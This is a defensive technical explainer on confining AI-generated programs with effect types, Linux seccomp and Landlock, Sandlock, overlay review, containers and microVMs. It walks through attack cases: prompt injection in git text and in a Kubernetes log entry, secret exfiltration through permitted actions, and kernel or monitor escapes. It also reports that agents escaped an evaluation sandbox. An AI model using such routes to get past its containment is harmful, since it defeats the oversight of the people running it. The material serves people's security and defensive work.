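The effect set of `main` changes from {read, spawn, write} to {read, revision, write}. If the model's code tries to start anything else, it doesn't compile. The host's function, which the model can't change, does the following:

| Part of the call | What the host fixes |
|---|---|
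| Program | The full path of git, in a directory the sales program can't write to |
| Arguments | One query for the current revision, with nothing from the CSV file |
| Working directory | The repository in /data, which is read-only for the sales program |
| Environment | Empty, apart from variables the host sets |
| Configuration | The user's settings ignored, hooks and file monitoring turned off |
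| Result | Only a revision identifier of 40 or 64 hexadecimal digits |
| Amount | One call, with a limit of a few seconds |
| Inherited restrictions | No network, no writing, and reading only what git needs |

The check that the result contains only hexadecimal digits keeps other repository text out of the report. Commit messages and branch names may come from strangers and could contain a prompt injection, which hexadecimal digits can't express. The host also needs a counter to enforce the limit of one call.

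If the host knows in advance that the report needs the revision, it can run git before the sales program starts and pass in the identifier as a string. The sales program then needs no permission related to git, and the host no longer has to count calls.

In both versions, git reads a repository that somebody else may have written. A bug in git could let a damaged or malicious repository take control of the process. The host may also overlook a configuration option that starts another program, particularly an option added in an upgrade. The inherited restrictions limit the harm in either case. Without them, the compromised git process or the program it started would run with all the user's permissions, even though the sales program passed every check.

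## What does the operating system enforce that a compiler cannot?

Every program, including git, depends on the kernel to carry out its system calls, so the kernel can restrict a program written in any language. It can also restrict a program that a faulty type check let through. If a compiler bug leaves a hidden network call in the sales program, the call still has to go through the kernel, which can refuse it.

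The kernel has less information about the program than the compiler does. It can't determine whether `summarise` is pure, or whether the bytes in a file write came from a customer's comment.

### How Linux handles a request to open a file

Suppose the sales program runs on Linux and opens /data/sales.csv. The language's runtime turns this into a system call named openat and places these values in the processor's registers:

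```
call number    openat
argument 1     the directory where the search starts
argument 2     the memory address of the text "/data/sales.csv"
argument 3     flags: open for reading only
```

A seccomp filter is a small program that a process installs in the kernel, and the kernel runs it at every system call, before anything else. The filter receives the call number and argument values and returns an action, such as allowing the call, making it fail with an error or killing the process. A filter for the sales program could refuse calls that mount filesystems or control other processes. It would allow openat, and it could check that the flags request only reading. But it could not check which file is being opened, because it receives only the memory address of the path.

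The kernel then looks up the path in the process's mount namespace. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a system resource, such as the tree of files, the list of processes or the network interfaces. If the user built a mount namespace that contains only /data, /out and the system's libraries, a request for a key in ~/.ssh fails because no such file exists there. A program in a network namespace with no outside connection can't reach other machines. Namespaces can hide resources, but they offer no fine-grained rules for using the ones that remain. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) notes that they weren't designed for access control, and that their complexity can cause security problems when untrusted processes manipulate them.

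Landlock checks the file that the kernel has found. This Linux feature lets any process restrict itself without administrator rights. The process gives the kernel a ruleset that grants actions on directories and everything below them:

```
/usr     read, execute
/data    read
/out     write, create files
```

If a Landlock rule lets a program read files under /data, the kernel lets it open /data/sales.csv for reading. If /data also contained a symbolic link to a private key stored elsewhere, Landlock would check the key's real location and refuse access. Rules within one ruleset only add permissions, so a user who grants access to /data can't add another rule to exclude a customer list inside it. The user would have to grant access to sales.csv alone.

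A ruleset must also declare which kinds of action it controls. Landlock refuses a declared action unless a rule allows it but doesn't restrict undeclared actions, so a ruleset that declares only file actions leaves the network unrestricted. The available kinds depend on the kernel version. Early versions couldn't stop a program from emptying a file it wasn't allowed to write to. Landlock gained rules for TCP connections in version 4 of its interface and for UDP in version 10. Both kinds of rule specify port numbers but not hosts, so a program allowed to use the standard web port can reach any web server on that port.

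Salaün recommends that applications use whatever features the running kernel supports, so that users of older kernels get at least some protection. This is sensible for a program that restricts itself as a precaution, but a host running untrusted code should refuse to run it if the kernel doesn't support a rule the host depends on.

Once the file is open, the program holds a file descriptor, a number that it uses for later reads. Landlock doesn't check those reads again. A descriptor that the process opened before the restrictions took effect also keeps working, so the host should close any that the sales program doesn't need.

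### Why the filter can't judge a path

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter can't follow a memory address to the text stored there, such as a file path. This limit prevents a race in which another thread sharing the memory could change the path after the filter approved it but before the kernel used it.

Seccomp can also pass a call to a supervisor, a separate process that can read the program's memory. If the supervisor reads a path, approves it and tells the kernel to continue, the race returns, because the program can change the path before the kernel reads it again. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* therefore says that this mechanism must not be used to make security decisions. A supervisor can safely let a call continue only if another control would block the changed call.

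The supervisor can avoid the problem by copying the path, checking the copy, opening the file itself and giving the program the resulting descriptor. The original call never continues, so changing the memory has no effect. Landlock avoids the race because it checks the file after the kernel has looked it up.

The Linux kernel documentation says that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering reduces the amount of kernel code a program can reach, and so the number of kernel bugs it could exploit.

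### What git inherits

When the sales program starts git, the controls differ in whether they carry over:

| Control | What happens when a restricted program starts git |
|---|---|
| Linux namespaces | Git runs in the same ones unless something moves it |
| Seccomp filter | Git has the same filter |
| Landlock | Git has the same rules and can't remove them |
| Capsicum (FreeBSD) | Git stays in the restricted mode |
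| pledge (OpenBSD) | Git follows a separate list of promises |
| unveil (OpenBSD) | Git starts with no unveil restrictions |

Git can add Landlock rulesets of its own, and the kernel then allows an action only if every ruleset grants it. An unprivileged process must give up the ability to gain privileges before it installs a seccomp filter or a Landlock ruleset. Otherwise it could impose misleading restrictions on a program that runs with administrator rights. By default, Landlock restricts only the thread that applies the ruleset and whatever that thread later starts. The host can avoid leaving other threads unrestricted by applying all restrictions in a new process just before the sales program begins.

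OpenBSD's tools, pledge and unveil, instead assume that a careful developer knows what the program will need. A program calls pledge to promise that it will use only certain groups of operations. Its first call to unveil hides the whole filesystem except one path, as OpenBSD's *UNVEIL(2)* explains, and it can reveal more paths until it disables further calls. Breaking the promise ends the process, and files hidden by unveil appear not to exist, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Unveil*. A hostile sales program would not call unveil, and OpenBSD's *Unveil*, a set of slides, describes it as unsuitable for wrapping around a finished program.

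Capsicum, which originated on FreeBSD, is closer to the capabilities in Scala's types. After a process enters Capsicum's restricted mode, it cannot open files by their global names and has to work through descriptors it already holds. A host could open sales.csv for reading and report.md for writing, then pass the program only those two descriptors. This gives the program exactly the access the job needs, but the program must accept descriptors, and most ordinary scripts open files by name.

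### Sandlock

Sandlock combines Landlock, seccomp and a supervisor on Linux. It needs no administrator rights or container images. The kernel enforces the rules it can decide alone, and the supervisor handles the rest. The sales policy would divide as follows:

| Rule | What enforces it in Sandlock |
|---|---|
| Read under /data, write under /out | Landlock |
| No network | Landlock and the seccomp filter |
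| Start git, once | The supervisor counts processes, but can't reliably recognise git by name |
| At most 10 file writes | No built-in limit |
| 5 seconds of processor time | No built-in total; the supervisor can only slow the program down |
| 256 MB of memory | The supervisor adds up the memory addresses the program requests |

The memory limit relies on intercepting requests, and some kinds of memory growth bypass it. Wang and Zheng consider it adequate for buggy code but recommend control groups against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine.

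If a program may contact only certain hosts, the supervisor copies the requested address, checks it against the allowlist and makes the connection itself through a duplicate of the program's socket. Changing the original address after the check has no effect, so this avoids the race that the Linux manual page warns about. When a program starts another program, Sandlock lets the original call continue, so it first freezes every thread and process that could change the arguments, and refuses the call if it can't freeze them. The manual's general warning therefore doesn't rule out this design, but the user must trust the supervisor to handle every such case correctly.

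The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. For example, an agent may need the network to install packages but not to run the tests that follow. The host can supply a function that detects the start of the test program and withdraws network access. Because an attacker can rename a program, Wang and Zheng use this detection only to add restrictions and do not rely on it as a barrier.

A user can also split a job into stages with different permissions and connect them with pipes. One stage could read the sales file in /data but have no network access, and a second could send the totals to a server but have no access to /data. The kernel then prevents the second stage from opening the sales file, but it doesn't inspect the bytes in the pipe, so a hostile first stage could send customer names instead of totals.

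Wang and Zheng measured the cost on one six-core machine with 8 GB of memory, using Redis, a database server, for the throughput tests:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 260 ms |
| Redis write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 57,000 |
| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | about 1.5 ms |
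| Round trip of a small message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The last row uses the slower path, in which the supervisor handles each message. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter for a call to a language model that takes a second. Redis is a favourable test because it does most of its work through calls that the kernel handles alone. Wang and Zheng give no timings for a program that opens thousands of files, as software builds often do, while the supervisor redirects its writes.

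Ten checks of allowed and forbidden actions also gave the results the policy required. They show that the ordinary rules work, but none of them was an attempt to break out.

### Holding back changes for review with ef

A sandbox normally allows or refuses an action when the program attempts it. Lamprou and colleagues' command-line tool `ef` instead lets the program change files in a private copy of its environment, then asks the user which changes to keep. A user would put `ef` before the command that starts the sales program.

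The tool relies on OverlayFS, a Linux filesystem that combines layers of directories into a single view:

1. It places the real files in a lower layer, which the program can read but not change.
2. It adds an empty upper layer and starts the program in new namespaces, where it finds the combined view in place of the real filesystem.
3. When the program changes a file, OverlayFS stores the new version in the upper layer. When it deletes one, OverlayFS records a marker that hides the original.
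4. After the program ends, ef lists the contents of the upper layer and applies or discards them, in whole or in part.

If the sales program overwrites an old report, the user can find the change in the list and discard it. Later commands can also run on top of unapproved changes, so an agent can keep working before the review.

Lamprou and colleagues tested ef on 23 tasks. They compared file checksums after each task and found that applying all the changes gave the same result as an ordinary run.

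| Tasks | Running time compared with no isolation | Speed compared with Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Five scripts from ChatGPT | 1.1 to 1.9 times as long | 1.3 to 225.7 times as fast |
| Four data-processing scripts with tracing | 1.0 to 1.7 times | 1.5 to 18.7 times |
| Five repositories with risky git hooks | 1.0 to 1.3 times | 1.4 to 4.2 times |
| Four JavaScript packages with install scripts | 1.2 to 1.3 times | 4.8 to 5.8 times |
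| Five Unix commands with tracing | 1.7 to 8.3 times | 1.6 to 2.2 times |

The tool took 165 milliseconds to run a command that creates no files, so very short tasks slow down the most. The Docker times include creating a container and copying files in and out. Sharing a folder with the container would avoid much of that copying, so the largest ratios overstate the usual advantage.

Lamprou and colleagues state that ef is for mistakes and accidents, not for programs that try to bypass it. For example, one user ran a script in which a model gave several images the same name, and ef saved the originals from deletion. ef can discard a program's file changes, but it can't recall a message the program has sent. One option turns off the network and another hides chosen files, but the user has to select these options.

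Review also becomes impractical when a program makes many changes. The JavaScript installation scripts created between 7,391 and 8,565 files each. An optional module uses a language model to summarise such a list, but the user could miss a dangerous file if the summary leaves it out. For the sales program, an automatic rule that keeps only report.md would be more reliable.

### Containers, gVisor, microVMs and WebAssembly

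Sandlock and ef leave the program on the same kernel as everything else on the machine. Other kinds of isolation share less:

| Isolation | What the program shares with the host | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | The kernel and permitted parts of the filesystem | about 6 ms, measured |
| Docker container | The kernel | about 260 ms, measured |
| gVisor | The part of the kernel that gVisor itself uses | about 200 ms, rough figure |
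| Firecracker microVM | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | about 100 ms, rough figure |
| WebAssembly | The process that contains the runtime, and any functions the host supplies | no comparable figure |

All the times come from Wang and Zheng, who measured only Sandlock and Docker. The rough figures are good enough to tell a delay of a few milliseconds from one of a few hundred, but not to rank gVisor against Firecracker.

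A container combines namespaces, control groups and usually a seccomp filter with a packaged set of files. The program can't reach the host's other files unless someone shares them, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. gVisor runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the contained program and the host's kernel. This second kernel answers most system calls itself, so the contained program can reach less of the host's kernel. But some build tools run more slowly under gVisor or make system calls that it handles differently from the host's kernel.

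A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own stripped-down kernel. A program that takes over this kernel still has to escape from the virtual machine monitor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Amazon runs its customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, according to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM over Sandlock when mutually hostile customers share a machine.

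A WebAssembly program can't make system calls, so it calls functions that the host supplies instead. A host could give the sales program one function that reads sales.csv and another that returns the git revision. Somebody must first compile the program, or the interpreter it needs, to WebAssembly. The user also has to trust the runtime. If the program runs in the same process as the host's secrets, it may be able to read them through speculative execution.

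Prasakis points out that these designs share a kernel but aren't all equally weak. A container and a strict kernel policy expose different things, and which is safer depends on the attack. Whether people use a sandbox at all matters too. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 people who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's own network, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate for developers in general.

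### Harm through files that the program may use

A sandbox can't prevent the misuse of files that its policy makes available. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so the two permitted actions together make the key public. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

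Their remedy gives each tool call its own policy. Tool developers put a small sandbox around every operation that reads files, writes files or uses the network. A static analysis then checks that the tool uses these sandboxes and passes on each call's policy unchanged. If the policy identifies the key as secret, this would allow an ordinary publication but refuse one that includes the key. Adam and colleagues assume that somebody supplies a correct policy, and they tried the method on only one real tool server. For the sales program, granting access to sales.csv alone is simpler.

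Writable shared folders expose files even when the program runs in a microVM. Prasakis designed SideKernel to protect only the host files that the user hasn't shared. If the user shares a home directory for convenience, a hostile agent can delete or encrypt everything in it without escaping the microVM. The host can share /data as read-only, provide an empty output folder for each run, and copy the report out after the program ends. A backup helps if the program has to edit files in place.

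A permitted write can also take effect later, outside the sandbox. NVIDIA warns that coding tools often run hooks and start-up commands from configuration files in the project folder, where the agent may write. If a sandboxed program changes such a file, the developer's editor may run the attacker's command with all the developer's permissions. NVIDIA therefore recommends blocking every write to these files, even inside the project, without an approval button that lets users override the block, so people would have to edit the files by hand. It also recommends running the whole editor in the sandbox, including its hooks and extensions, to limit the damage from any file the rule misses.

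A host that runs the sales program can be stricter still by accepting only an ordinary file named report.md from /out and deleting everything else there, including hidden directories and links.

### Bugs in the kernel or the virtual machine monitor

Every program under Sandlock or in a container can make system calls to the host's kernel, which also enforces the program's restrictions. A hostile program may therefore escape all of them by exploiting a suitable kernel bug. A strict seccomp filter blocks system calls that the program doesn't need, and prompt updates fix known bugs. NVIDIA recommends using a separate kernel where possible.

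A microVM reduces the number of ways to reach the host but doesn't eliminate them. The virtual machine monitor still handles the guest's disk and network requests, and it can have bugs. The user can limit the harm from an escape by running untrusted code on a machine that holds no valuable secrets. NVIDIA also advises replacing sandboxes regularly, because an agent's credentials and source code otherwise accumulate in them.

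### Services behind a network allowlist

Many agents need some network access, so their users allow a few hosts, such as a package archive or a model provider. But an allowlist controls only which hosts an agent can reach. If an allowed website accepts uploads from anyone, the agent can send a secret to an attacker's account there. Wang and Zheng add that several services may share one network address, so a rule that permits the address permits them all.

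Sandlock can enforce more precise rules by sending web requests through a local proxy, which checks each request's method, host and path before forwarding it. A user could allow downloads from a package archive but block uploads to it. If the connection is encrypted, the proxy can check these details only if the confined program accepts the sandbox's own certificate. Otherwise Sandlock can control only the destination. It looks up each permitted host name once, at the start, so an attacker can't redirect the name to another address during the run.

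NVIDIA also recommends limiting name lookups to trusted servers, since a program can hide data in the names it looks up. It advises keeping credentials out of the agent's environment and injecting them only where needed. When an unusual connection requires a user's approval, the user should approve each instance, because a standing approval also covers later connections that nobody has considered.

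The allowed service may have a vulnerability that lets the program reach other machines. OpenAI found in July 2026 that agents in one of its security evaluations had escaped their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Prasakis cites this incident as an example of how complex it is to confine capable agents. Operators should treat every reachable service as part of the trusted base, update it as promptly as the sandbox, and isolate it from machines that the agent has no reason to contact. If a job needs only fixed files, as the sales report does, the host can fetch them beforehand and give the program no network access.

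## Which attacks does each layer stop when all are used on one program?

Suppose the user now runs the sales program under every control at once. The host, meaning the trusted software that launches the program for the user, starts from a single description of the policy:

```
read        /data
write       /out, at most 10 times
revision    once, through the host's own function
network     none
pure        summarise
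processor   5 seconds
memory      256 MB
elapsed     60 seconds
```

The last line is new and stops a program that waits without computing. The revision line removes the permission to start git and instead has the host make a fixed call, which runs in a second sandbox that has no network and can only read /data. The sales program therefore never needs to start another program.

Most lines turn into a rule for more than one layer:

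| Policy line | Compiler | Library and host | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read /data | Allow the effect `read` | Compare each path with /data | Make /data readable |
| Write /out, 10 times | Allow the effect `write` | Compare each path and count the writes | Make only /out writable |
| Revision, once | Allow `revision`, forbid `spawn` | Run git once with fixed arguments | Refuse to start other programs |
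| No network | Forbid `net` | Offer no network function | Provide no network connection |
| Pure summarise | Require the type String →{} String | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Time and memory | No equivalent | Stop the program at each total | Limit the whole group of processes |

A tool could generate much of this table from the description. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock already generates most of the last column from a single policy, and it will not run on a kernel too old to enforce the rules. Odersky and colleagues suggest that types could also describe which resources a sandbox provides, which would connect the first column to the last, but leave this for later work.

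### When the layers disagree

If people write the rules for each layer separately, the rules can end up inconsistent. Suppose the compiler and library allow only /data, but an operator has shared the whole disk with the sandbox because an earlier job needed it. The sales program runs normally, so nobody notices that the library's path check is now the only protection for ~/.ssh. If the sandbox hid /out instead, the first run would fail and somebody would fix the rule. Errors that make a layer too permissive therefore tend to last longer than errors that make it too strict.

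Two layers can also use the same word for different things. *Per-Package Compile Time Sandboxing*, a proposal for the Mojo language, gives the example of a function that is allowed to use files but not the network. The function can still send data to another machine by writing to a file on a network drive. The operating-system sandbox's network rule may not stop this either, because the kernel, not the program, connects to the file server.

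The same numerical limit can also mean different things in different layers. The library counts one write each time the program saves a file, but saving a large file may take hundreds of system calls, so a kernel-level limit of ten would stop a legitimate program. Sandlock counts the memory addresses a program requests, while a control group counts the memory it uses. The Java runtime, on which Scala programs usually run, reserves far more addresses than it uses, so a limit of 256 MB could be generous in a control group but unworkable in Sandlock.

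### Six faulty versions of the program

One faulty version tries to read a private key in ~/.ssh. The effect `read` covers every path, so the program compiles. The library is the first layer to stop the read, because the path is outside /data. If the program gets around the library, the kernel returns a file-not-found error because the sandbox contains no home directory. If the operator has also exposed the whole disk, the program gets the key. It still has no network, so the key can leave only in the report, in printed output or through a covert channel.

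Suppose `summarise` calls itself forever. A host that requires a total function, as Koka defines it, would reject the program before it starts, along with some programs that would finish. With a Haskell-style check, the program starts, and the supervisor kills it after 5 seconds of processor time. A program that waits instead of computing runs until the 60-second timer expires. If the supervisor crashes, a control group can still keep the loop from taking the whole processor, but the program runs until somebody notices and stops it. The host should discard any half-written report.

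A version that starts hundreds of helper processes doesn't compile, because `spawn` isn't in the allowed set. If the call gets past the compiler, the kernel blocks the helpers from starting. A limit on the number of processes has to leave room for the runtime's own threads, because Linux counts those too. Without that limit, the control group still counts the helpers' memory toward the same 256 MB, so the kernel kills processes in the group before they use up the machine's memory. Under the earlier policy, which allowed `spawn` for git, the compiler would have accepted this program and a run-time check would have acted first.

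The next version uses an unchecked cast to disguise a network call as a pure function. The safe-subset check rejects the cast. If a compiler bug lets a similar trick through, the program may be able to bypass the library and call Java's network functions. The kernel would then block the connection, but it can't restore the purity guarantee. If the sales figures were in TACIT's Classified wrapper, the program could now print them, and the output would go to the model that wrote the program.

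The policy does not forbid copying the customer names into the report, and `summarise` can return every name and still be pure. The user could add a rule that labels the names as confidential and the report as public. It would be easier for the host to delete the name column before the program starts, which works however hostile the program is.

The last version of the program leaves the first row out of the total. No layer stops it, and NVIDIA treats inaccurate output as the user's responsibility. The host can check a simple sum by recomputing it with trusted code, but somebody has to read a paragraph that explains why sales fell to check it.

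### Attack classes and layers

The table below extends these cases to wider classes of attack. Each mark is correct only if its condition holds. "Does not address" means the layer has no relevant rule, even when it works perfectly.

| Attack class | Effect set and safe subset | Purity of `summarise` | Library checks and budgets | Git rule | Operating-system policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data over the network | Prevents, if library labels are correct | Prevents inside `summarise`, if the check is sound | Prevents, if the program can't avoid the library | Prevents through git, if git's sandbox has no network | Prevents, if no connection or network drive remains |
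| Reaching other files | Does not address | Prevents inside `summarise`, if the check is sound | Prevents, if the program can't avoid the library | Prevents through git, if its sandbox hides them | Prevents, if the sandbox exposes only what the policy lists |
| Starting other programs | Prevents, if every way to start one has the label `spawn` | Prevents inside `summarise`, if the check is sound | Prevents, if the program can't avoid the library | Limits to one fixed call, if the host sets the arguments | Prevents, if the rule covers every way to start one |
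| Using up the machine | Does not address | Does not address | Limits, if the counter is outside the program's reach | Limits git, if the host also times it | Limits, if the group contains every process |
| Bypassing the types | Prevents, if the compiler has no relevant bug | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Limits the harm, if its rules are as strict as the types |
| Exploiting a kernel bug | Limits, if programs can't make system calls directly | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Limits, if the filter blocks the faulty call |
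| Signalling through time or failure | Does not address | Does not address | Limits, if the host hides causes and fixes the release time | Does not address | Does not address |
| Copying names into the report | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |
| A wrong but permitted report | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |

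Some of the layers marked in the same row depend on the same condition, so they can fail together. For example, if a library author gives a network function an empty effect set, both the effect check and the purity check accept it.

### A reference architecture for Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) applies the same method to agents that repair Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run an organisation's programs. The design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. It has seven layers: identity, authorisation, isolated execution, network rules, a gateway that checks every tool call, protection of secrets, and detection of unusual behaviour. Approvals and budgets apply across all of them. A table matches each of ten threats to at least two layers.

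In one walkthrough, an attacker uses a log entry to instruct any agent that reads it to reduce the checkout service to zero running copies. An agent with read-only tools reads the log and passes a summary to the agent that plans changes. If the planning agent follows the instruction, the gateway refuses any request for zero copies. If the gateway is misconfigured, the cluster's central server is supposed to refuse the same request under its own rule. Narasimha puts the rule in both places because the gateway has more information about the task, but an agent with a stolen credential might bypass it.

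However, the printed rule for the central server would probably miss this request, leaving one layer to stop it instead of two. The rule applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster, but in the architecture the agents send their changes through tool servers, whose accounts are in a different section. Narasimha describes the listings as illustrative and elsewhere asks for rules that also cover the tool servers, which would fix the problem.

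Narasimha reports no measurements but proposes a test that would find such gaps by turning off the upper layers and checking that the lower one stops the attack alone. The test also needs a permitted action that should succeed. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), a paper on a protected workspace for coding agents, reports that two groups of attacks failed on Linux because a configuration error had hidden the agents' working folders. Those attacks would have failed under any policy.

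### Do layers multiply protection?

If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule, which multiplies the miss rates of all the layers, and stresses that it needs correcting when failures aren't independent. *Defense in Depth* (2019) corrects it with a dependence factor, which is above one when the defences tend to fail together.

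The correlation between failures, φ, leads to the same correction. It is 0 for independent failures and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same attacks. For two layers with miss rate p, the share that both miss is p² + φ·p(1 − p):

| Correlation φ | Both layers miss | Dependence factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 6.7 |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 15 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

The two middle values come from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which tested seven defences against jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules. Failures correlated positively, between 0.30 and 0.75, in all fifteen pairs of defences the researchers could measure. Most of the associations they examined disappeared when they controlled for the difficulty of each attack, which suggests that hard attacks defeat several defences at once, but they concluded that their data couldn't settle the cause.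 All seven defences protect a language model, so the values are only illustrative for a compiler and a kernel.

Experiments with ordinary software suggest the same thing. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that using different designs often brings a significant gain, but usually a much smaller one than if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper predicts that shared mistakes will be a worse problem when one model builds, defends and tests the software. The model that writes the sales program therefore shouldn't also draft its policy.

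A compiler and a kernel share little code, so a bug in one is probably weak evidence of bugs in the other. But an error in their shared policy can make both miss the same attack. Suppose each layer misses 5% of attacks. If their failures were independent, 0.25% of attacks would get past both. If 2 percentage points of each layer's 5% come from a single policy error and the other failures are independent, about 2.1% get past both, more than eight times as many. If the policy error accounts for all the failures, 5% get past both, and the second layer stops no additional attacks.

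Generating every layer from one description keeps the layers consistent, but it also copies any mistake into all of them. If the user writes `/` instead of `/data`, every layer allows access to the whole disk. NVIDIA recommends company-wide lists of critical files that neither a user's settings nor an approval can open. Such a list would catch this error if somebody maintains it separately from the generated rules.

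A miss rate also describes a particular set of attacks, and an attacker can keep trying. If the joint miss rate is 0.25%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. A host that lets a model resubmit rejected programs should limit the number of attempts. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021), which models attacks on computer networks, found that assuming independence overstates the effort an attacker needs, unless the attacker can exploit every vulnerability.

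### Tests of combined layers

No published study appears to have tested an effect checker, a purity check, budgets and an operating-system sandbox together on the same attacks. The closest is Zhao's test of Aegis OS, which has no type-checking layer. Aegis OS gives each agent a copy of the project inside an operating-system sandbox. A proxy filters the agent's network requests, and a policy engine controls which tool calls it can make. A person approves changes before they reach the real project, one at a time or for a set period.

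Zhao ran 80 attacks, ten in each of eight categories, and none succeeded on macOS or Linux with protection on. All 80 succeeded without protection because Zhao had designed them to. Zhao also imitated the simpler sandboxes built into coding tools, and 68 attacks succeeded against this imitation, or 48 with the network turned off. These totals understate how well the simpler sandboxes confine hostile code, because 20 of the attacks concerned conflicts between agents editing the same files, and another ten damaged project files that such a sandbox leaves writable on purpose.

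Zhao then switched off one component at a time, and each time the category of attack that component guarded against became possible again. This is good evidence that every component was needed. It also suggests that no component backed up another, so the result doesn't support multiplying their miss rates.

Operators should also check that a layer exists before they rely on it. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five products with their default settings. In two of them, the process between the untrusted code and the host's kernel ran without any system-call filter. In two others, the filter allowed 55 and 84 system calls. The default version of one product's virtual machine software had not changed for 399 days.

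### Which layer should carry the weight?

Safescript is a small language for agents' code. Its developers argue that a restricted enough language needs no separate sandbox. A safescript program can't open files, start other programs, loop freely or call itself. The names of servers and secrets must appear literally in the source, so before the program runs, a tool can list every server it may contact and the data that may reach each one. The host then runs the program inside the host's own process, without starting a container.

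The sales program can't be written in safescript as it stands, because safescript has no operations for files or git. But the host could read the CSV file, pass the amounts to a safescript function that adds them up, and write the report itself. The function would need no servers or secrets, so for a job this small the language provides most of the confinement. Safescript is less suited to larger jobs because, according to its documentation, it can't sort a list.

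The documentation also claims that users need no time limits because every program ends. A program that doubles a string forty times does end in principle, but the string would have over a trillion characters, so the host still needs a memory limit. Because the program runs in the host's process, a bug in the interpreter could also expose everything in that process's memory.

NVIDIA would rely mainly on operating-system controls, which also cover subprocesses. It considers three controls mandatory: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the project folder, and writes to configuration files anywhere. It expects such restrictions to make lists of forbidden commands redundant unless somebody misconfigures the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the project folder but doesn't require it. With the mandatory controls alone, the first faulty version could read the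 private key but couldn't send it to an arbitrary site.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that built-in operating-system sandboxes take thousands of lines of code. One large project leaves isolation to outside services. Another declined to build a partial sandbox inside its own process because one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

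One commenter on the Mojo proposal calls the idea "Security Theater" and expects coding agents to grant every effect because that is the quickest way to remove errors. Granting every effect would defeat a check if the agent can edit its limits, but not if the user sets them in a file the agent can't change. Another commenter would treat agents' code like random code from the internet and audit it before running it outside a sandbox.

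Odersky and colleagues regard sandboxes and types as complementary. They recommend a sandbox for security-critical deployments because it covers the commands a program starts and any escape from the language's runtime. Types cover what happens between permitted operations, such as reading a private file and then calling a cloud model. The Mojo proposal gives a different reason to keep both. A program like ssh needs files and the network, and a sandbox alone gives every library in it the same access, including one that only parses text. Effect types can deny that access to the parsing library. The proposal is expressly not meant to replace containers, WebAssembly or Landlock, and it sets no limits on resources.

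The complementary view fits the sales program best, but the layers aren't equally urgent. For a user who can set up only one, the operating-system sandbox is the best choice, because it also confines git and programs in other languages, and it still works if the compiler has a bug. Types are worth adding when a program has to use data it must not reveal, or when stopping halfway would do damage. Even Hu and colleagues, who rely on run-time checks for safety, see a use for checking generated drivers in advance, because this makes a refusal during the run less likely.
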